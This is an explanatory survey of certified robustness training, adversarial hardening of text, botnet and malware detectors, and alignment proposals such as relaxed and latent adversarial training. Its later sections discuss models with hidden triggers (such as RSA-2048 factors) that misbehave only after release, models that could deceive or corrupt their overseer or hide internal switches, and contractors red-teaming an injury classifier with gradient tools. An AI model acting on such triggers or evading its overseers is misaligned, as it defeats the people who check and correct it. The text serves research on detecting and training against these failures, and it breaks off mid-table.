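An obvious remedy is to give the adversary fewer impossible options. Methods such as CROWN do this by bounding each unit with sloping lines that preserve its dependence on the input. In the tiny network, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding these limits cancels x and gives a bound of exactly 1.

Training against tighter bounds nevertheless tends to give worse results, as Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same digit classifier with five relaxations and counted how many test digits they could certify at a budget of 0.3. The tightness score measures how well each relaxation certifies an ordinary network over a range of budgets.

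| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Digits certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that this could not happen with perfect optimization, at least when one relaxation is strictly tighter than the other, as hBox is compared with IBP. The best weights for the tighter relaxation would certify at least as many inputs as the best weights for the looser one. But gradient descent doesn't find those weights, for two reasons that Jovanović and colleagues identify.

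One reason is that the loss can jump. CROWN bounds each ReLU from below with either the line 0 or the line x, depending on whether the unit's range extends further below zero or above it. A tiny change in a weight can switch the line and cause a jump in the loss that the gradient doesn't reflect. The other reason is that under some relaxations, including DeepZ, the loss responds so non-linearly to the weights that the gradient is a poor guide to the next step. The IBP loss has neither problem.

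*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to remove the obstacle by smoothing the loss, though interval bounds are still the most effective for training according to the CTBENCH study. Even perfect optimization might not fully solve the problem, because Baader and colleagues proved that no relaxation that treats units one at a time can give exact bounds for a finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

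The paradox means that an adversary with many more impossible options can still produce the better network if its loss is easier to minimize, so developers choosing a training adversary have more to consider than its excess strength.

### Training on a smaller box

Müller and colleagues kept the interval calculation but applied it to a smaller region of inputs. Their method, SABR, first uses projected gradient descent to find a damaging image within the budget. It then draws a small box around that image, moving the box if necessary to keep it within the budget, and propagates intervals from that box alone. The ratio λ sets the box's size. At λ = 1 the method is IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes ordinary adversarial training.

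In the tiny network, the search would find an input such as x = 1, where the output is largest. With λ = 0.2, the box is the range from 0.6 to 1. The second unit is zero throughout this range, so the interval bound is 1, which is exact. Under a realistic assumption, Müller and colleagues proved that in larger networks the ranges leaving a ReLU layer grow more than proportionally with the ranges entering it, so shrinking the box reduces the error by a larger proportion. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that the size of the box used in training affects the tightness of the final bounds more than the nominal budget does.

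The drawback is that the training loss no longer limits the damage from every allowed change. For example, a bound for inputs between 0.6 and 1 doesn't cover x = −1. The adversary can still set the network's internal values but can no longer choose most of the inputs, so the training attack set no longer contains the realistic one. A separate program, called a verifier, therefore has to provide the guarantee after training. Modern verifiers use tight bounds and, if these fail, split the problem into cases according to whether particular ReLU units are on or off, which can take time exponential in the size of the network.

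Later methods make the same compromise differently. MTL-IBP adds the loss from an ordinary search to the interval loss, with adjustable weights. Two others also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), matches the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), matches its output probabilities.

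### Accuracy with and without a certificate

The CTBENCH study trained the same seven-layer network with each of the older methods. The table combines its CIFAR-10 results with results from De Palma and from Melis and colleagues for a network of the same design. "Standard" is clean accuracy, "attacked" is accuracy under a strong search, and "certified" is accuracy counting only images with a proof. EDAC is an improved form of adversarial training.

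| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 | 78.7 | 35.9 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.2 | 72.4 | about 0 | 79.0 | 42.5 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
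| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

When trained without an adversary, this network classifies 91.3 percent of unmodified images correctly. "About 0" means that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested 500 images on his own adversarially trained networks and certified 1.2 percent at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These networks may well be robust on many of the uncertified images, since attacks on them fail, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time.

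Shrinking the adversary's region helped at 2/255, where SABR gained 10.4 points of standard accuracy and 7.6 points of certified accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, it gained 4.2 points of standard accuracy and almost no certified accuracy.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the newest benchmark, compares each method's whole range of trade-offs instead of a single setting. With better tuning, SABR reached 82.0 percent standard and 64.1 percent certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 51.0 and 35.4 percent, close to the newest methods, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large budgets has stalled. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.0 percent at this budget in 2018. All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images.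 When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

The type of network may be part of the problem at 8/255. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change as the input changes, reached 54.8 percent standard accuracy and 40.4 percent certified accuracy. But at 2/255, its certified accuracy was only 56.9 percent.

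### Who needs a guarantee

Adversarial training is the better choice for a developer who wants the fewest errors under known attacks. At 8/255, EDAC's standard accuracy is 25 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its accuracy under attack is almost 6 points higher. But certified training provides a proof for about a third of the images, which holds against any future attack within the budget.

Such a proof is most valuable when a single missed failure could be disastrous. Kaulen and colleagues mention systems that advise unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres, and Melis and colleagues mention autonomous driving and medical diagnostics. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work on verifying networks for medical imaging, aircraft maintenance and power systems.

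The budget must also describe what can really go wrong. It plausibly does for a network that reads a few measurements, such as distance and speed, from sensors with known error limits. This is much less plausible for a car's camera, because attackers aren't limited to small pixel changes.

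## Text, botnet and malware detectors hardened on impossible inputs

An adversary that alters a photograph's pixels always produces another image, but many classifiers outside image recognition use features that must be consistent with one another. For example, a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) might use the number of connections a computer made, the bytes it sent per connection and the total bytes it sent. If the computer made 10 connections of 500 bytes each, the total must be 5,000. An adversary that edits the record directly can raise the total to 5,600 without changing the other numbers, a combination that real traffic could not produce.

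Attacks that use impossible inputs take little compute, so developers would like to train on them. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this training protects text, botnet and malware detectors against realistic attacks. It protected the botnet detectors completely, the text detectors partly and the malware detectors hardly at all.

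### Why realistic attacks are slow

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between problem-space attacks, which edit an actual object such as a program, and feature-space attacks, which edit the list of numbers that a classifier computes from the object.

There is usually no direct way to turn an altered list of software features into a program that has them. An attacker has to change the program and see how the features change, and a change meant to alter one feature often alters others. Pierazzi and colleagues also set four conditions for a realistic attack. It must use changes the attacker can actually make, preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code.

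These conditions take time to meet. Lucas, Pai and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that changing one byte of a program without regard to the others will probably break it. The malware attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used therefore runs each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can do no harm, to check that it still works. The table shows how long each of their attacks took.

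| Domain | Attack | What it changes | Realistic | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | Characters in important words | No | 0.15 |
| Text | PWWS | Words, using synonyms | Yes | 0.57 |
| Text | TextFooler | Words, using synonyms | Yes | 0.7 |
| Botnets | PGD | Any editable feature | No | 0.12 |
| Botnets | FENCE | Groups of features, kept consistent | Yes | 0.95 |
| Malware | PGD | Any editable feature | No | 0.002 |
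| Malware | MoEvA2 | Features, within written rules | No | 36 |
| Malware | AIMED | The program file | Yes | 45.3 |

The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the fastest attack in the same domain. At these speeds, 1,500 malware examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack on image classifiers. Realistic attacks also need more engineering, because someone has to write the domain's rules or build the sandbox, whereas standard software libraries include PGD.

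### Text: partial protection

Dyrmishi and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes), tweets (Tweet Offensive) and news stories (AG News). They trained it once on ordinary data and four times on text altered by attacks. One attack, DeepWordBug, might change "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy", while another, TextFooler, might change it to "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading tool caught 87.4 percent of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3 percent of TextFooler's, so the researchers counted DeepWordBug as unrealistic.

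The table shows the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Tweet Offensive | Ordinary | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
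| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| AG News | Ordinary | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Against PWWS, an attack that neither kind of training used, DeepWordBug training achieved 36 to 56 percent of the improvement from TextFooler training. It still achieved less than TextFooler training when extended to 20 passes, with about four times as many altered texts. DeepWordBug training also did not reliably preserve performance on unaltered text. On tweets, it lowered performance by 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 for TextFooler training.

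TextFooler and PWWS may not be fully realistic themselves. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024) reports a survey of 378 people which found that existing text attacks are impractical where humans read the text, so the comparison is most relevant to filters that work without human review.

### Botnets: complete protection

The botnet detector was a neural network trained on traffic from the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets, with new adversarial examples generated throughout training. PGD and FENCE could each change a record by a Euclidean distance of up to 12. All of FENCE's records satisfied the arithmetic rules, while none of PGD's did. The table reports clean performance as ROC AUC, the chance (in percent) that the detector rates a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one.

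| Botnet | Training | Clean performance | Accuracy under FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.5 | 0.0 |
| Neris | PGD | 97.3 | 100 |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.6 | 100 |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.5 | 84.9 |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.5 | 100 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.6 | 100 |
| Virut | Ordinary | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Virut | PGD | 78.8 | 100 |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.9 | 100 |

Training on impossible records fully protected the detector and hurt clean performance less than realistic training did, especially on Virut. One likely reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the detector, which kept its changes small.

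The three perfect scores overstate the result, because only the Neris detector was defenseless to begin with and the Rbot detector was poor at ordinary detection. FENCE is also a gradient-based attack, and these detectors were not tested against an attack that doesn't use gradients. Some of the apparent robustness could therefore mean only that the detectors' gradients had become less useful to an attacker.

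### Malware: almost no protection

The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. It used 24,222 features of Windows programs, such as the system functions they import. A random forest has no useful gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a separate neural network trained on the same data. They also ran MoEvA2, which evolves feature changes by trial and error, both with and without rules about which feature combinations are valid. For each attack, they added altered versions of 1,500 malicious files to the training data and retrained the forest.

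| Examples added | Examples obeying the rules | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.6 | 76.3 |
| PGD | 0% | 90.6 | 76.8 |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.7 | 75.4 |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.2 | 95.2 |

PGD's gain of 0.6 points is about six of the roughly 1,070 files tested. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. Enforcing the rules didn't help either. Every example MoEvA2 generated with the rules enforced obeyed them, but nothing guaranteed that a working program with those features existed.

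The 95.2 percent figure warrants some caution because the training and test examples both came from AIMED. The malware experiment did not test against a held-out attack, unlike the text experiment, where realistic training also worked against the held-out attack PWWS.

### Direction, distance and spread

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks moved each example, using three measures:

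- **Direction.** If a cheap attack moves an example by the vector u and a realistic one moves it by v, their cosine similarity is u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 if the two moves point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- **Distance, or "aggressiveness".** This is the distance the attack moves the example, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the class that the attacker wants. If the nearest harmless program is 10 units away and the attack moves the malware by 5, the score is 0.5.
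- **Spread.** This is the sum of the distances from an attack's examples to their common center.

They concluded that unrealistic examples help if they change the same features as realistic ones and move inputs about as far in a similar direction. The table compares direction and distance with the share of the benefit of training on realistic attacks (TextFooler, FENCE and AIMED) that training on unrealistic examples achieved, calculated from the accuracies above.

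| Dataset | Cheap attack | Similarity of direction | Distance, cheap attack | Distance, realistic attack | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
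| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

Attack direction distinguishes malware from text and botnets, but it cannot explain why the botnet detectors did so much better than the text detectors. The text figures may also be high simply because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured them in the language model's last layer, where any successful attack has to move a text from one class toward the other.

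Distance explains the results even less well. The two attacks on text moved examples almost equally far, but the protection was partial. On Neris, PGD moved records only a quarter as far as FENCE, yet hardening with PGD protected the detector fully. AIMED's average distance of 42.26 on malware is also a poor guide to a typical file, because a few extreme files probably account for most of it. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but the 629 almost certainly belongs to AIMED, because MoEvA2's distances average 0.02 over a few thousand files and can't vary that much.

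Spread explains the text results better. TextFooler's examples were between 6 and 104 percent more spread out than DeepWordBug's, depending on the class, so they reached parts of the space that misspellings did not. But Dyrmishi and colleagues did not calculate spread for the other domains. In their two-dimensional plots of the malware data, the MoEvA2 examples that obeyed the rules were more scattered than PGD's, yet training on those MoEvA2 examples still failed.

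The changes each attack could make explain more of the results. On botnets, PGD could edit every feature that FENCE could, with the same budget and without its constraints, so it could produce every attack that FENCE could. On text and malware, the unrealistic attacks were not stronger than the realistic ones, because they did not cover all the same changes. DeepWordBug, for example, cannot replace "poorly" with "faintly". PGD's changes to malware stayed far smaller than AIMED's largest ones, even when Dyrmishi and colleagues raised its budget. MoEvA2 changed only a small group of features describing how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed hundreds of others, mostly related to imported functions. Low risk on the training attacks therefore did not guarantee low risk on the realistic ones.

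Containment still doesn't fully explain the botnet result, because PGD stopped early and explored only a small part of its attack set. The detector also had one dominant weakness, which probably helped. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against either one kept the detector from relying too heavily on that feature.

Three domains are too few to settle the matter, especially because they also differed in the type of model and in how the altered examples entered training. *From Testing to Defenses*, a later summary of the work for general readers, acknowledges that the findings may not hold for other models, features or training methods.

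### Later tests on Android malware

A much larger study found that the result can reverse depending on the model and its features. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 detectors of Android malware. Their unrealistic attacks were PGD and JSMA, another gradient-based attack on the features. Their realistic attacks were PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none. The table shows results for neural networks, including the gain in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, over an undefended network. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The budget is the number of features the attack may change, in training and in the test.

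| Features | Training attack | Budget | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, sparse | None | – | – | – | 88.9 |
| 10,000, sparse | PGD | 50 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 89.7 |
| 10,000, sparse | JSMA | 50 | 59.3 | 48.4 | 89.0 |
| 10,000, sparse | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 89.1 |
| 10,000, sparse | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 90.4 |
| 379, dense | None | – | – | – | 82.8 |
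| 379, dense | PGD | 50 | 47.4 | 59.4 | 81.7 |
| 379, dense | JSMA | 50 | 51.2 | 65.4 | 81.5 |
| 379, dense | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2 | 31.0 | 82.6 |
| 379, dense | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 82.3 |

With the sparse features, training on PK-Greedy gave excellent protection against PK-Greedy but almost none against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, which produces impossible apps, protected against both. Training on one realistic attack can therefore fail to protect against others, a possibility the AIMED experiment did not check. With the dense features, the best attack to train on was a realistic one, EvadeDroid.

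Bostani and colleagues attribute these differences to how much the features changed in training overlap with those that attackers change. This resembles the port 443 result. Contrary to Dyrmishi and colleagues, they also found that their neural networks often became more robust when unrealistic examples made up more of the training data.

The loss in clean performance depended heavily on the model. PGD training barely affected the neural networks, but it lowered a linear classifier's F1 score from 86.1 to 72.6 with the sparse features and from 71.3 to 51.8 with the dense ones. Training on realistic attacks lowered the linear classifier's score by at most about one point. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible examples push the boundary between the classes into regions where no real app can be, and that a linear classifier is too rigid to adapt without misclassifying ordinary apps.

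Work on other tabular data (records with fixed columns, such as credit applications) also suggests that the choice of model matters. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduced a stronger attack that produces only inputs allowed by the rules of the data. For each of four datasets, at least one of five network designs could withstand it after adversarial training. *TabularBench* (2024) used this attack to compare defenses and found that adding artificial data to improve ordinary accuracy can reduce robustness.

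### Cheaper examples that resemble real attacks

A test on part of a commercial antivirus product supports training against realistic attacks. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a model that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened. They listed the edits an attacker could make to a report without breaking the malware, and used reinforcement learning to train a program to combine them. With up to 1,000 edits, this program evaded the original model 73.8 percent of the time. Its success rate was 72.2 percent after the model had gradient-based adversarial training, and zero after the model was instead trained on feasible edits only. Accuracy on unaltered reports was about 99 percent in every case.

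Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that developers should train against all feasible changes and no infeasible ones. The zero they report applies only to the edits on their list, because they used the same list for training and testing, although they trained a new attacker for the final test. Their advice works best when a developer can list nearly all realistic attacks.

They also point out that defenders have an advantage, because an attacker needs a working program while a developer needs only the features that such a program would have. Editing the reports directly took 45 hours, compared with an estimated seven years for generating and running the altered programs. Bostani and colleagues used a similar shortcut to cut the time per realistic example from over 200 seconds to about one second, although a single pass of training with PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours.

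Training examples may not even need to be feasible if they resemble real attacks closely enough. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues tried a method called Greedy on detectors that read a program's raw bytes. It overwrote randomly chosen bytes with whatever values best fooled the detector, ignoring the program's structure. Training on the altered files gave some protection against all three of their realistic attacks, but less than training on working malware, and it made the detectors much less accurate on ordinary files.

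Lucas, Lin and colleagues describe the improved version, GreedyBlock, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). They kept the altered files closer to the original data, imitated real attacks more faithfully and discouraged the detector from relying on a few bytes. Although the altered files still don't run, the resulting detectors were on average 54 percent more robust and 7 percent more accurate on ordinary files than those from earlier work, including detectors trained on working malware. They also took 91 percent less computation to train.

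## Relaxed adversarial training and the injury classifier

A developer with enough time can generate realistic attacks on a malware detector, even if each takes 45 seconds. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, worry about failures that an adversary may not be able to trigger at all during training. One of their proposals, relaxed adversarial training, gives the adversary extra powers so that it can show that a model would fail on some input without having to produce that input.

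### Failures that a search will miss

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for a powerful AI system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He worried more about malign failures, in which the system uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, than about honest mistakes. Adversarial training is the natural remedy, but some failures may remain however long the adversary searches. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 24th takes about six months and the 30th takes 34 years. A computer a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures in the same time.

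Ordinary testing gives weak assurance too, as Evan Hubinger (2019) calculated in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose that a model has behaved acceptably in n test situations, that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, and that the model meets the same mix of situations after release. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in the next m situations is then

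m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, this is about 1 percent for the next 10,000 situations and about 50 percent for the next million.

A model that waits for a particular signal before misbehaving breaks the assumption that testing resembles use. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he and Hubinger were writing. Someone might publish the factors one day, and they could then appear in the model's input. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not produce an input that makes it misbehave, because it would have to factor the number first. It could, however, easily describe the dangerous input as "any text containing two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048".

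The same problem arises with any signal that is easier to recognize than to create. Hubinger also considered a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An adversary in 2019 could not even have shown that such a proof existed.

An early version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives a less convincing example, in which a model misbehaves if the hash of its input (a random-looking number computed from the text) starts with 80 zero bits. Only about one input in 10^24 qualifies, so a system that processed a billion inputs a second would encounter one every 38 million years on average, although the paper describes such inputs as common enough to turn up in a large deployment. If the trigger required far fewer zeros, it would turn up sooner, but an adversary could also find it by trying many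 inputs, since computing a hash takes much less work than running a language model. The RSA example avoids this difficulty because the factors would reach the model through publication rather than by chance.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano argues for a stronger adversary by considering how one could prove a model safe. The simplest proof would list every possible input and show that the model responds acceptably to each, but the list would be impossibly long. Verification methods such as interval bounds shorten the proof by allowing the adversary more attacks, and Christiano pointed out that choosing those extra attacks carefully can also make the adversary's search tractable.

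But these methods need an exact definition of failure, and nobody can write one that covers every catastrophe. Christiano suggested starting instead with an overseer that can recognize a catastrophic response, then extending the overseer's judgment to the wider set of attacks.

In Christiano's version of relaxed adversarial training, the adversary proposes a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation rather than the situation itself. The overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in any situation that fits the description. Christiano set two conditions. First, if the model would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily. Second, a good model must be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs without much difficulty. The description "an input that contains X" meets the second condition, but "inputs that would cause the model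 to want to kill everyone" does not, because it already includes the failure it is meant to test for, so no model could pass.

Hubinger found it awkward to rule out such descriptions by hand, and he also wanted likely situations to count for more than unlikely ones. He therefore proposed penalizing a model M by the product of two probabilities:

L(M) = P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy)

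Here x is an input that the model M receives after release, α is the adversary's description, and C(M, x) means that M acts unacceptably on x. The formula multiplies the probability that an input fits the description by the probability that the model acts unacceptably on an input that fits. The adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest, and the developer trains the model to make it small.

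The table applies the formula to a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, using invented probabilities.

| Description | Chance that an input fits | Chance of an unacceptable action if it fits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a million | 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Is about cryptography | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Any input at all | 1 | 0.00009% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
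| Written by a mind-reader to make the model kill | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 100% | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The mind-reader is a far stronger adversary than any real one, but this hardly affects training because the formula gives a description less weight the less probable it is. The other three descriptions receive the same penalty because each covers all the inputs that contain the factors. This penalty equals the model's total probability of acting unacceptably on an input, which is about 900 unacceptable actions per billion inputs.

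The third row also shows that the formula does not strictly need an adversary, since the developer could ask the overseer how likely the model is to misbehave on any input. But a good description makes the overseer's job easier. An overseer who finds the part of the model that checks for factors can see that the model will probably misbehave when they appear, but would struggle to arrive at 0.00009 percent without that clue.

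### What the overseer has to see

Hubinger acknowledged that his formula moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities. For those estimates, he proposed using an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model while answering. This overseer should have all the model's knowledge. But it depends on the model it is checking, so a model already disposed to deceive its developers could corrupt the check. One safeguard is to have an older, trusted version of the model oversee each new one, as long as the model does not become able to deceive its overseer between checks.

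The overseer also needs transparency tools, which reveal what a model is computing. Hubinger wanted them to show what the model has learned about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what objective it pursues (if any), and how it would act in situations that nobody can construct, such as one containing the RSA factors. Developers could build tools to inspect finished models, reward a model during training for being easy to understand, or design networks with separate parts for knowledge and goals.

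An overseer should assume that a model might be dangerous until there is good evidence otherwise. The hardest requirement is therefore that some capable model is transparent enough for the overseer to tell that it is safe, and that training can find that model without too much extra difficulty. Hubinger thought the approach had little chance of working without such transparency.

Training on what the tools reveal could also make the tools less reliable. Christiano warned that many rounds of this training might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they cannot. He thought developers with any doubt about the tools should treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away. A commenter on Hubinger's post similarly worried that the penalty would teach a model to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that the check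 only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the developer faces ordinary overfitting to the check, not a model trying to defeat it.

### Jermyn's Surgeon

In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposed a version closer to something a developer could run. The model being trained, called the Agent, processes an input. Its adversary, called the Surgeon, looks at the Agent's activations and searches for a change, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that would make the Agent's output as bad as possible. The developer then trains the Agent to behave well despite the change.

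If the Agent contains a switch that turns on when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, the Surgeon can turn it on directly, without having the factors. Jermyn compared the Surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts, which a safe Agent should be able to have without acting on them. He wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search program because a complicated neural network might develop its own aims and train the Agent to share them.

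An unrestricted Surgeon would always win. If the goal is a language model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can force the word out by editing the last layer, and the Agent can do nothing about it. Jermyn therefore proposed three limits:

- The Surgeon cannot edit the last few layers.
- It can change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10 percent.
- It can change each activation only by a limited amount.

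If the Agent still loses every time, the limits are too loose. Jermyn suggested finding the right ones on small models and perhaps relaxing them as the Agent improves.

One commenter objected that the size limit could protect the switch that the Surgeon needs to find. Suppose the switch reads 0 normally and 100 when the factors appear, and the Agent misbehaves above 50. A Surgeon that can add only 5 to any activation cannot flip it directly. It would have to find small changes to many earlier activations that together turn the switch on, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead. A Surgeon that can add 5 to each of 100 activations can add 500 in total. If only that total were limited, it could add a little over 50 to the switch alone.

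Jermyn liked this idea and added that the limit should depend on the Agent's weights, which determine how large its activations can become. Rescaling the weights can make a fixed limit ineffective. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output the same, but the Surgeon then needs an edit 100 times as large to have the same effect.

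Another commenter asked whether the training would make the Agent's internals harder to read, since an Agent can also resist the Surgeon by hiding its switches. Jermyn agreed that the training would push that way, but hoped the Agent would learn to recognize a thought like "kill people" and not act on it. Someone else doubted that an Agent could hide its activations deliberately, because it would have to know and control them. A further reply pointed out that this could happen without intent, since training might favor whatever lies just beyond the Surgeon's ability to find. Uesato and colleagues' obscure image classifiers are a simpler case of the same problem, since they resisted particular searches without being robust. A more powerful Surgeon would find more, but a safe Agent must still be able to beat it, and nobody in the discussion knew whether a Surgeon could meet both requirements.

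Jermyn did not expect the method to work on a model that was already skilled at deception, so developers would have to use it from the start of training. He suspected that early deception would be a fairly simple circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behavior. A commenter noted that this assumes deception develops gradually. Jermyn agreed and added that a model assembled from pretrained parts might become deceptive more suddenly.

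Training against edited activations could also weaken useful abilities. In a separate discussion of the RSA example, someone pointed out that a well-behaved model may need to predict what a hostile opponent will do. An adversary could connect this ability to the model's own actions and make it look dangerous, so training might weaken it. Jermyn's post reported no experiments, but Casper and colleagues later tested activation attacks on models with planted triggers.

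### An experiment with real text

At Christiano's suggestion, the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried a more conventional approach. Its adversaries were people who could change only text, so they could not have found a trigger like the RSA factors, but they had far better tools than most attackers.

The system continued pieces of fan fiction. A language model read three sentences and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected the proposal if it seemed to introduce or worsen a physical injury. The system kept trying, up to 100 times, until the classifier accepted a sentence. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, because people could recognize them fairly easily but nobody could define them in code. Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the results to its training data:

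1. Contractors wrote stories containing injuries while watching the classifier's score, and could submit one once the score fell below 5 percent. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 reworded these stories. The researchers kept 12,514 versions that still fooled the classifier, and people checked each one for injuries.
3. Contractors edited existing violent passages with special tools, producing 4,904 examples. The tools highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top.

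The highlighting used the classifier's gradients, which an outsider normally cannot see. These were an extra resource, but a patient attacker could have written the same text without them. The contractors also had one extra power, which was that they could write sentences the story generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly because enforcing a restriction would have slowed the work. They also thought a future AI system might deliberately try to get past its filter, and its past outputs would then be a poor guide to what it might write.

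### Results of the injury classifier

The table compares the classifier before and after all three rounds. Both versions trained on the same number of examples, but in the later version adversarial examples replaced some of the ordinary ones. The quality score is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the filtered story to an unfiltered one, so 50 percent means no loss in quality.

| Measure | Before | After |
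|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, with tools | 13 | 26 |
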